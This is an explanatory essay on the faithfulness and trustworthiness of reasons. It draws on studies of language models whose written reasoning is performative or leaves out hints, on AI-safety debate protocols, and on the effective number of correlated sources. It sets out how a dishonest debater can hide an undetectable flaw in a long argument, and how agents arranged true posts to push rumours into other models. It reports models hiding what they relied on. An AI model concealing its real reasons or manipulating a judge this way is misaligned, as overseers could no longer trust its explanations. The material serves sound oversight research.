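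Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A result near zero means that they rose together, as expected if the model is working out the answer in its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier MMLU questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so even its reasoning on hard questions was partly performative. The lower scores on GPQA-Diamond agree with the earlier evidence that models need written steps for hard tasks but not for easy ones.

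Some signs of doubt in the text seem to reflect real uncertainty in the model. Backtracking, reconsideration or a stated realisation appeared in about 2 of every 100 steps in DeepSeek-R1's responses when the probe was confident throughout, compared with 4.5 of every 100 in its other responses. In one response, the text mentioned a difference between two versions of Python, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether such remarks came before or after a change in the probe's confidence.

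Reaching an answer early is also different from misreporting the reasons for it. The probe predicts which option the model will choose, but not why. An analyst may be certain that a company will default as soon as she has read its accounts, and then write a long memo that accurately explains what she saw in them. The memo is misleading about how much she deliberated, but it gives her real reasons. The same could be true of a model that recalls a fact at once and then writes it out, or of one whose forecast is fixed before its reasoning begins.

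The geometry example showed that the text of a step is a poor guide to how much it matters. Du and colleagues also measured how rare the important steps are. They called a step consequential if it durably changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In maths solutions by the small model Qwen3-1.7B, with extended thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. Even among the 0.5% of steps that specially trained models ranked highest, only 8% to 16% were consequential in correct solutions, though about 72% was achievable. In wrong solutions, the share was 55% to 60% for the stronger of these models.

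Du and colleagues also found that the model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step in 24% of responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. Their inference that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins goes too far, because their measurements let the model continue reasoning from each point. A model that reliably works out the answer as it writes would also score highly from the start. They recognise the same limit for a logical expression, where a step that evaluates one part may be indispensable but count as unimportant because the model would almost always get it right. Boppana and colleagues made the model answer immediately, which gives better evidence that it has already decided.

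### What silence about a hint can mean

Some researchers doubt that planted hints reveal much about ordinary use. Du and colleagues call them unnatural, and their own results show that a hint can change the reasoning under study. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which readers strongly agreed that the author had behaved badly, and added a hint that the author had done nothing wrong. The model agreed with the hint's verdict 37% of the time without the hint and 95% with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. A model given an answer has little left to reason about, so experiments of this kind probably overstate how often models reason only after deciding. The objection applies less to Gema and colleagues' work, because agents routinely find their users' preferences in emails and notes.

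Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that changing a prompt is a crude way to find out what a model relied on. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so an answer that changes after a hint is added may have nothing to do with the hint's content. Repeating the runs and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning can help show whether the content made the difference.

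A model that doesn't mention a hint isn't always concealing it, either. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how that process works. It would then be like Maier's participants, who couldn't report a hint they didn't know they had used. Training models to predict their own behaviour might help. In some cases in *Lie to Me*, however, a model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer. Ignorance can't explain those cases, though a model might omit the hint merely because answers are supposed to be short.

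Boppana and colleagues suggest that models keep giving reasons after they have decided because of how they are trained, not because of ignorance or deceit. Training that rewards mainly the right answer usually keeps the text relevant and free of blatant falsehoods, since irrelevant or false steps tend to lead to wrong answers. But it does little to make a model brief, or to make it state early on that it has already decided. A human colleague would normally do both without being asked, so readers who treat the text as a colleague's explanation will expect more than the training provides.

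The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber question whether the purpose of reasons is to record how someone reached a view. On their theory, people reason mainly to persuade others and to evaluate what others say in return. Someone who reaches a view by intuition and then looks for arguments is using reasoning for its purpose, and the audience checks for bad arguments. Fisher and Keil's results fit this theory fairly well, since the judges were harder on the arguments than the writers were, and asking people to consider counterarguments stopped those who cared most from overrating themselves at the outset.

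Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend treating language models' explanations as arguments for a person to weigh. They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with that recommendation. A client can judge for herself whether weak cash flow is a good reason to expect a default, regardless of how the analyst came to cite it. But she can't treat the analyst's confidence as additional evidence about the cash flow if the analyst would have been just as confident with healthy accounts.

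## The view that an argument can be judged apart from its author

If a client can read the accounts herself, it may not matter whether they influenced the analyst who cited them. On this view, a listener only has to ask whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. The speaker's actual reasons for believing the conclusion are irrelevant, and an unfaithful justification does no harm to anyone who can check the argument.

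The view works best in mathematics. Suppose someone claims that a long list of logical constraints can all hold at once. Finding values that satisfy them may be extremely hard, but anyone given a set of values can check it by substitution. Similarly, a reader can check whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines, and a valid proof establishes its theorem even if a liar found it by accident.

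### Argument and authority

Yudkowsky extends the idea beyond mathematics in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). In his example, Arthur hears surprising claims about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Knowing only who they are, Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. Both then make equally good technical cases, and Arthur checks the references and finds that they hold up. Barry should now have at most a minor advantage.

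The reason is that true claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that such arguments exist. Once a listener has the arguments, the belief adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument)

Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and, when it is on, makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%, but should raise it to 90% on learning that the sprinkler is on. For someone who already knows the sprinkler is on, learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate. In probability theory, the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

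Yudkowsky accepts that listeners can never entirely stop relying on authority. An expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and some steps in an argument depend on judgement that takes decades to acquire. The listener also has to understand the argument.

The equation holds only if the listener also hears everything the expert's belief rests on. Yudkowsky includes this condition in his example of a weak argument, where the speaker assures Arthur that the argument is the best he can give and contains all the support he took into account. But if Barry publishes a simplified argument while his belief rests on decades of handling similar rocks, his belief is still evidence after Arthur has read the argument. Unless the argument is conclusive, a listener needs a faithful and complete justification before she can ignore who gave it.

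### What selection does to true reasons

Speakers also choose which reasons to give. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with the two biases equally likely at the outset. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker's rule was to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

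The same thing happens with reasons. Suppose ten independent considerations bear on a claim, and each favours it with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A speaker reports three favourable ones whenever at least three exist. Taken at face value, each multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so three of them give a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4. But the listener has really learned only that at least three of the ten were favourable, which was very likely either way:

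P(at least 3 of 10 | true) / P(at least 3 of 10 | false) = 0.988 / 0.833 ≈ 1.19

A listener who began at 50% should therefore move to 54%, not to the 77% that the face-value calculation gives. If the speaker had twenty considerations to choose from, the ratio would be only 1.004.

A conclusion fixed in advance is therefore a hidden dependency of every argument chosen to support it. For example, an analyst who has bet against a firm's shares might report that it pays its suppliers late, has lost a large customer and is about to lose its finance director. Each fact has its own evidence root, so a client who traced them would find no shared source. But the analyst looked for all three because he wanted to predict default, and if one had proved false he would have looked for another. A client who treats them as a fair sample of the evidence makes a mistake much like counting three summaries of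 one credit-rating report as three reports. This can happen without dishonesty, since people who reach a view by intuition also search for reasons to support it.

Yudkowsky took a harsher view of such arguments in *The Bottom Line*, which describes a clever arguer trying to persuade people that a particular box contains a diamond. He held that what the arguer writes is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), the blogger dkl9 replies that an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is some evidence that the claim is true. The ten considerations support dkl9, because the ratio of 1.19 is above 1 and an advocate's failure to find even three favourable considerations would put the odds at nearly 14 to 1 against the claim.

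Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. Someone who knows a dispute well has probably heard the best arguments on her own side, so she can't assume the speaker is hiding more of them.

Mathematical proof avoids the problem because a false claim has no valid proof, however long someone searches for one. With ordinary evidence, a false claim usually has several true facts in its favour, and how strongly they support it depends on how the speaker chose them.

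### Two advocates and a judge

Courts deal with selective evidence by hearing two opposing sides, on the theory that one side or the other will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. This works only if the two sides can present enough of it. Suppose an opponent follows the same rule as the speaker above and reports three considerations against the claim. The listener now knows that between three and seven of the ten were favourable. A count in that range is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so her confidence in the claim returns to what it was before either side spoke.

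*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debates in which two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, including attacks on each other's statements. A human judge then decides which agent said the most true and useful things. Each agent tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

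For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below a number so large that no judge could count them. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in two, Bob points again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test without trusting either of them.

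Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play in a debate, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. Without debate, such a judge can check only answers that come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which two agents revealed a few pixels to an image classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

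Human judges seem to benefit from debate too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI advocate, which might be defending either answer, didn't help (accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%), as we would expect from the selection example. But the questions had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not far above guessing.

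Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentational devices such as jargon and padding moved 369 human judges an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whichever side was right.

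### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A more serious difficulty arose when researchers tried debate with people in both roles. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument that contains a fatal error without either side knowing where it is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The method works as follows:

1. The debater starts with the answer it has to defend.
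2. It picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must support the answer if the judge accepts it.
3. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and implies the answer, and then repeats the process many times.
4. By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has a stock of false sub-claims that it can assume, which makes a wrong answer easy to defend.

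The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed. If an argument has a hundred steps and one is false, a judge who checks five at random will find the error 5% of the time. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones are often just as long. A dishonest opponent can also always insist that an honest argument has a mistake somewhere.

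Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. The dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so one of the two sub-claims must be false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one was false, for any X, could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a debate, since the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the honest proof. They found the physics arguments in their experiments much harder to tell apart.

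Honest debaters often have to give unfaithful arguments, which don't reflect how they reached their conclusions. Barnes and Christiano therefore rejected unfaithfulness as a way to recognise obfuscated arguments. An expert may know the answer through intuitions formed over many cases, but have to construct a longer argument from steps that a layperson can check. She may never have examined some of those steps, so she can't always defend them well. Judging arguments apart from their authors can thus force honest speakers to give reasons that they don't rely on.

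### Making fragile arguments lose

Theorists have since changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have Alice split her claim into sub-claims, while Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a sub-claim and argue that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself, she can't show that his low estimates are wrong, so Bob wins. He needs only about as much computing power as she does.

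However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many sub-claims a little. To win, Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If every workable argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting false claims, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. In the July 2026 version, they corrected an error in their main theorem caused by defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities. An honest Bob's win is still guaranteed only on average over many questions.

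*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for each individual question. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick at random from the two thirds she relies on, and his chance of finding a false one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or a quarter. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

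When each sub-claim needs its own argument, the process repeats. Three levels of argument like the first one would give Bob at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so he would have a 95% chance of catching it over about 190 debates. With 99 sub-claims at each step, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 statements. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judges only to answer questions.

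This is good evidence that a judge can assess some very large arguments without trusting their authors. But the guarantee depends on the assumption that a majority of papers settles the question. If most of the papers reuse one flawed survey, following the majority is a bad rule, and checking papers against that rule won't reveal the problem unless the judge notices the shared survey.

The proofs also assume that judges answer correctly, which the experiments on presentation give reason to doubt. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study agents that must learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts. They show that for any *d* greater than 1, some problems require only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* times *k*. By contrast, in ordinary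 learning from labelled examples, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels. They also describe problems that opposed debaters can never learn, but that debaters can learn with a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate and raise objections in good faith. So even in theory, opposed advocates are sometimes worse than speakers who want the judge to get the answer right.

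### True statements that add up to a rumour

Checking an argument's premises doesn't reveal an error in an unstated step. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters in their debates made true claims with a misleading overall implication. They responded by letting the honest side challenge whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer, but most listeners have no opponent to raise that challenge.

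Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested how AI agents respond to true evidence chosen to suggest a rumour. They used 1,090 false or unverified Twitter rumours about six news events. For each rumour, three agents running GPT-4.1-mini selected true material about the event and arranged it into a series of posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. Another model read the posts, reported its conclusion, and was then asked whether the posts supported the rumour.

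Overall acceptance exceeded 65% in 12 of the 14 models tested. One rumour held that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death, and a model inferred that he had died first. In posts about the Sydney café siege, a model assumed that a count of 13 people referred to hostages.

The selection and arrangement of the facts strongly affected whether models accepted the rumours. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% when a single agent wrote the posts from one prompt. Asking two of the models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours. A separate AI judge that saw the posts and five agents' reports still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours, depending on the group of models, and majority voting did no better. Many of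 the 14 models were small, and none was among the strongest available by late 2026. Some may already have believed a rumour, since the events were famous.

A reader can't detect the trick by noticing which post had the most influence, because that post can be good evidence or merely a suggestive detail. Hu and colleagues found that removing the most influential post reversed a model's acceptance of the conclusion in 15.5% of cases, compared with 4.8% for a random post. But when they built artificial stories in which the facts did establish the conclusion, individual posts varied in influence at least as much as in the misleading stories.

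They therefore built a monitor that checks whether any single post would establish the conclusion if it were accurate. For example, reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but an official closure notice would establish it. The monitor labels each post and sets aside those that are only suggestive. If the posts strongly promote a conclusion but none establishes it, the monitor warns the agent, which can then answer "uncertain".

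Hu and colleagues tried this on four models with 158 rumours and 80 true claims written in the same style. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers invented new names and rewrote the posts. In the rewritten version, accuracy with the monitor reached 68.3% to 76.8%. A model that rejected everything would have scored 66.4%, so these gains are less impressive than they look. The models were also first allowed to answer "uncertain" when the warnings were added, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution.

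The monitor also can't detect support that comes from several posts together. It found a single post that established the conclusion for only 38.8% of true claims, though this was well above the 6.3% for rumours. Most good forecasts combine many facts, none of which is enough alone, so a client who applied this test to her analysts would reject much of their best work.

### Reasons that move the speaker and reasons that persuade

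Many advocates who wouldn't spread a rumour still give reasons that didn't convince them. Suppose an analyst expects a firm to default mainly because its chief executive was evasive in a meeting. She knows her client's investment committee won't act on a hunch, so she cites weak cash flow in her report instead. She believes every figure in the report and thinks weak cash flow is a reason to expect default.

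This view has some merit. The committee can check the cash flow but not her impression of the chief executive. People who start from different premises also need some way to argue, and a speaker who reasons from her listeners' premises can show them what their own views imply. The honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments had to do something similar whenever their real reasons were too hard to convey.

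But the committee will assume that the cash flow convinced her. If a member shows that the figures are less worrying than they look, she won't change her forecast, and the committee won't understand why. The committee also can't criticize her real reason, although one of its members might have known that the chief executive is evasive with everyone.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues offer a way to decide such cases. They hold that an act is honest to the extent that it gives others objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. In conversation, this means following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which require speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. They add a maxim of Consideration, which says that a speaker shouldn't assert something if she has reason to believe her listener would think her evidence too weak to rely on, given what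 is at stake for him.

In one of their examples, a general called Orelia tells her king that they will win a battle, because her oracle has said so. She is fully honest only if she believes the king would also want to plan a battle on an oracle's word. The honesty of an assertion therefore depends partly on whether the speaker thinks the listener would accept her reasons.

The maxim concerns the evidence that the speaker actually has, so it doesn't necessarily favour giving whatever reasons the listener will accept. If only the oracle had convinced Orelia, it would hardly be honest of her to cite the size of the army instead, even if she knew that the king distrusted oracles. The same reasoning suggests that the analyst may rest her forecast on the cash flow if it would justify the forecast by itself. But if she needs the hunch to be as confident as she is, the committee is relying on evidence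 that it would reject.

The maxim also covers selection the speaker isn't aware of. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Suze, whose wish to make her friend Jeremy happy leads her to notice only the strengths of his music. She sincerely believes it is great, but she knows she sometimes flatters people without realising it. If Jeremy is deciding whether to play the music to a producer, she isn't fully honest when she simply praises it.

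How much a speaker must disclose depends on the purpose of the conversation. A therapist can keep personal beliefs private without being dishonest, because sharing them wouldn't help the patient. Everyone in court knows that a barrister has chosen arguments for one side. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that the social role of AI systems is much less settled, which leaves it unclear what honesty requires of them. A user may not know whether an AI agent is advising her or arguing for someone else.

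An advocate can remove most of the problem by saying that an argument isn't the one that convinced her, or by explaining how she chose it. This can also make her more persuasive. In the ten-consideration example, if she reports that seven were favourable and three were not, her report has a likelihood ratio of about 5.1. If she reports only three favourable ones, a listener who allows for selection will use a ratio of 1.19. Reporting all ten helps any advocate who has at least six favourable ones, so a listener has some reason to be suspicious of an advocate who won't say how many she looked at.

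## The view that listeners must know which claims share a source

Suppose three analysts each give a client true premises, sound reasoning and a full count of the considerations they looked at. The client still can't tell how confident the three reports together should make her until she knows whether the analysts all relied on the same evidence. People who hold this view think a listener must know how several reports came about to judge how far to believe them together, however carefully she has checked their content.

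### Two analysts who agree

Bara proves this with a small example. Suppose a client thinks a firm is as likely to default as not. Two analysts are each right 70% of the time, whether or not the firm will default, and both forecast default.

If the second analyst simply copied the first, hearing both is no different from hearing one. The client would hear these two forecasts with probability 0.7 if the firm is going to default and 0.3 if it isn't, so

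P(default | both forecast it) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.700

Now suppose the analysts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the firm will default, one analyst's forecast doesn't help us to predict the other's. They are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so

P(default | both forecast it) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845

The client hears the same thing in both cases, so any rule that computes a probability from only the forecasts and the analysts' accuracy must give her the same number *q* both times. The correct answers are about 0.145 apart, so *q* must be wrong by at least half of that, or 0.072, in at least one case. The best compromise, 0.772, is wrong by that much in both. Choosing *q* at random doesn't help, because the average error in at least one case will still be 0.072 or more.

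Bara's theorem states this for any accuracy *p* between 0.5 and 1. The correct confidence is *p* when the second report is a copy and *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) when two agreeing reports are independent. The unavoidable error is half the difference between these values, so no rule of this kind can both ignore copies and give independent agreement its full weight. The error grows with more reports. Ten copies still justify only 70% confidence, but ten independent forecasts of default justify 99.98%, so any single answer is wrong by at least 14.9 percentage points in one of the cases.

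The client can sensibly allow for her uncertainty about copying, but she has to get her estimate of how often analysts copy from somewhere other than the forecasts. If she thinks beforehand that copying is as likely as not, she should end up 75% confident of default. She should also raise her probability of copying from 50% to 63%, because copies always agree while independent analysts of this quality agree only 58% of the time. If her initial estimate of copying is badly wrong, her answer will be too.

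The theorem is about bare verdicts, so it doesn't apply to a proof or to accounts that the client can check herself. But the same difficulty arises whenever she has to take part of a report on trust, such as the analyst's claim about what a supplier said.

### Why retelling a source adds no information

If a client receives a dozen reports about a firm, all derived solely from one credit-rating report, the client can't learn more about the firm from them than from the rating report itself.

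Anyone who has the rating report could in principle produce the other reports from it without learning anything more about the firm, rolling dice wherever the writers made arbitrary choices. So whatever she could work out from the dozen reports, she could also work out from the rating report alone.

Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information I(Θ; Y) measures how much, on average, learning Y reduces one's uncertainty about Θ. Let Θ be the state of the firm, E the rating report and Y all the reports that descend from it. Someone who has E learns nothing more about Θ from Y, so E and Y together contain only I(Θ; E). But E and Y together can't contain less information than Y does alone. Therefore

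I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

This is the data-processing inequality, a standard result that Bara calls the "no-minting" principle when applied to evidence. Bara uses the term "epistemic Sybil" for the extreme case, a report that adds nothing to those the listener already has. The term comes from the Sybil attack in computer security, where one participant in a network poses as many. Whether a report is an epistemic Sybil depends on what the listener has already heard, so an accurate copy may be very useful to someone who hasn't read the original, even though it adds nothing for someone who has.

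The bound holds only if the reports draw on nothing except E. A language model asked to paraphrase a rating report may correct or add to it using what it learned in training. The paraphrase could then contain information that the rating report lacks, so its evidence root would no longer be the rating report alone.

### How much several readers of one source are worth

A second reader of the rating report may still catch something the first missed. Bara uses a simple model to work out how much this is worth.

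Let θ be the true value of some quantity, such as the firm's debt. The source gives a figure E that is wrong by a random amount with variance σ². Each of *m* readers then tries to extract this figure, and adds a random reading error with variance ν²:

E = θ + ε,  Rᵢ = E + ηᵢ

All the errors are independent and normally distributed. When we average the *m* reports, the reading errors partly cancel, but every report contains the same source error, so that stays. The variance of the average is therefore

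σ² + ν²/*m*

As *m* grows, this falls towards σ² and never goes below it. No number of readers can correct a mistake in the document itself.

Now compare readers who each have a separate source of the same quality. A single report has variance σ² + ν², so the average of *n* independent reports has variance (σ² + ν²)/*n*. To find how many of them would be as informative as our *m* dependent ones, set the two variances equal and solve for *n*:

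*n* = *m*(σ² + ν²) / (ν² + *m*σ²)

Let ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of a single report's error variance that comes from the source. This is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σ² + ν² gives

*n* = *m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

This is the effective number of reports. If ρ is 0, the source is perfect and all the error comes from reading, so the effective number is *m*. If ρ is 1, the readers make no errors of their own, so every report is a copy and the effective number is 1. In between, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large *m* is.

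| Share of error from the source (ρ) | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Leslie Kish used the formula for survey samples in 1965, and *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler with deriving it for experts in 1985. It is exact only when all the reports are equally noisy, every pair is equally correlated and the errors are normally distributed, so it is a rough guide for real documents and arguments.

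Bara uses the same model to simulate how close a group of readers comes to the information bound when the true value, the source error and the reading error all have the same variance. One report contains 0.29 bits of information about the true value. Sixteen readers of one source together provide 0.48 bits, while the source itself contains 0.50. Sixteen readers would provide 1.58 bits if each had a separate source.

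### Errors that the readers share

So far the readers have made their mistakes independently. That is unlikely if they trained at the same firm, and even less likely if they are copies of one language model. Suppose the correlation between two readers' errors is γ. We can then split each reading error into a part that all the readers share, with variance γν², and a part of their own. The shared part doesn't cancel in the average any more than the source error does, so the variance can now fall only to

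σ² + γν²

The formula for the effective number still holds if we replace ρ with the larger value (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²).

Bara measured γ for a small language model that read short memos about 100 fictional companies and had to work out the total revenue from each memo. Each memo stated one division's revenue outright, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The source accounted for about a third of the error variance (ρ = 0.33), and the correlation between repeated readings of the same memo was 0.719.

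With these figures, 32 readings of a memo would count as about 2.8 independent reports if the reading errors were independent. Because the errors are correlated, they count as only 1.2. Measurements on 300 other invented companies agree with this. Averaging 32 readings instead of taking one reduced the error variance only from 9,177 to 7,510, whereas independent errors should have given a drop from 7,627 to 2,678. Bara turned to correlated errors only after the assumption of independence had failed, but the estimate of γ came from separate data, and the prediction based on it fitted at all six group sizes tested. The experiment covers one model and one kind of memo, which is too little to justify using 0.719 elsewhere.

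Shared errors in interpreting evidence matter even when there is no shared document. If three analysts with separate evidence all use the same faulty formula for estimating default risk, their forecasts will tend to be wrong together. A client who asks only about their sources won't discover this, so she needs to ask about their methods too.

### Whether numbers count

Philosophers discuss the same problem when they ask whether someone who can't judge a dispute should side with five experts against three. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives two reasons for doubt. A guru's followers may believe whatever the guru believes, and rumours spread through people who have no access to the facts. In both cases, ten believers make the claim no more credible than one does. Yet under a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, anyone whose opinion is better than chance should get some weight. Goldman points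 out that a large enough following would then outweigh almost anyone.

Goldman's argument uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable some evidence is if a hypothesis H is true than if it is false. When two experts X and Y both believe H, the ratio is a product of two fractions:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)]

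The right-hand fraction is what Y adds. If Y is a blind follower, Y agrees with X whether or not H is true, so the fraction is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right, because the fraction is then 0.8/0.8. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For the two independent analysts, the fraction is 0.7/0.3, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.700 and 0.845.

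Y's agreement therefore counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief independently, such as through another experiment. Or Y may have listened to X's reasons, considered objections X never thought of, and found that those objections fail. Since a smaller group can be better at telling right claims from wrong ones, Goldman doesn't think a layperson should side with creationists if they outnumber evolutionary biologists.

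In a comment that Goldman reports, the philosopher John Pollock suggests that listeners may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. In the two-analyst example, this policy gives exactly the right answer for independent analysts but is wrong by 0.145 for copies, twice the error of the best compromise. The policy is reasonable where copying is rare, but much less so where an agent can produce ten versions of a document in a few seconds.

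### What a dependent opinion can still add

Many philosophers assume that only independent opinions add weight, which Adam Elga calls "completely uncontroversial". But *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's multiplication is ordinary probability theory, so any exceptions must be cases where an opinion looks like a mere reflection but the right-hand fraction isn't 1.

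Barnett's *Belief Dependence* discusses Jennifer Lackey's cases of this kind using a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. Lackey points out that Chad might, for example, have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or he might not have looked at the problem but first considered whether Beth was good at logic. In both cases he exercised some judgement, and it seems that his agreement should count for something.

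The arithmetic supports Lackey. Suppose an analyst is right 70% of the time, and a colleague repeats her forecasts but finds and corrects half of her mistakes. They agree when she is right (70% of the time) or when she is wrong and he misses it (15%), so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. That is nearly as high as the 0.845 for two independent analysts who are each right 70% of the time, even though the colleague starts from her forecast. Part of the reason is that he is more accurate than she is.

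Vetting the source can help just as much. Suppose half of all analysts are right 90% of the time and the other half guess, and are right 50% of the time, so an analyst chosen at random is right 70% of the time. A colleague who knows nothing about the firm repeats an analyst's forecast only if he thinks she is one of the good ones, and he judges this correctly 80% of the time. A forecast he repeats is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The improvement over 70% comes entirely from his evidence about the analyst.

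Barnett accepts that such agreement can raise our confidence but attributes the increase to the vetting. If we already knew that Chad had judged Beth reliable, it would make no difference whether he then copied her in the exam. A client could get the same benefit by asking the colleague what he thinks of the analyst.

Lackey draws a stronger conclusion, that we never need a principle about dependence to explain why some opinions add nothing. If Chad copied without any thought, he was irrational and therefore not Beth's epistemic peer, and we can disregard him for that reason. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, define peers as people who share all their evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. Barnett replies that a blind copyist is exactly as accurate as the person he copies, so he is still a peer if we judge peers by their accuracy.

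Barnett also describes a case in which nobody is irrational and nobody copies. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and her method is right 90% of the time. Millions of other people go by how the chicken struts, which is also right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either method. If Dawn thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it is male, the two possibilities are about equally likely. The strut-watchers may never have met, but their opinions count as one because they were bound to agree. In Bara's model, they would be readers with perfectly correlated errors.

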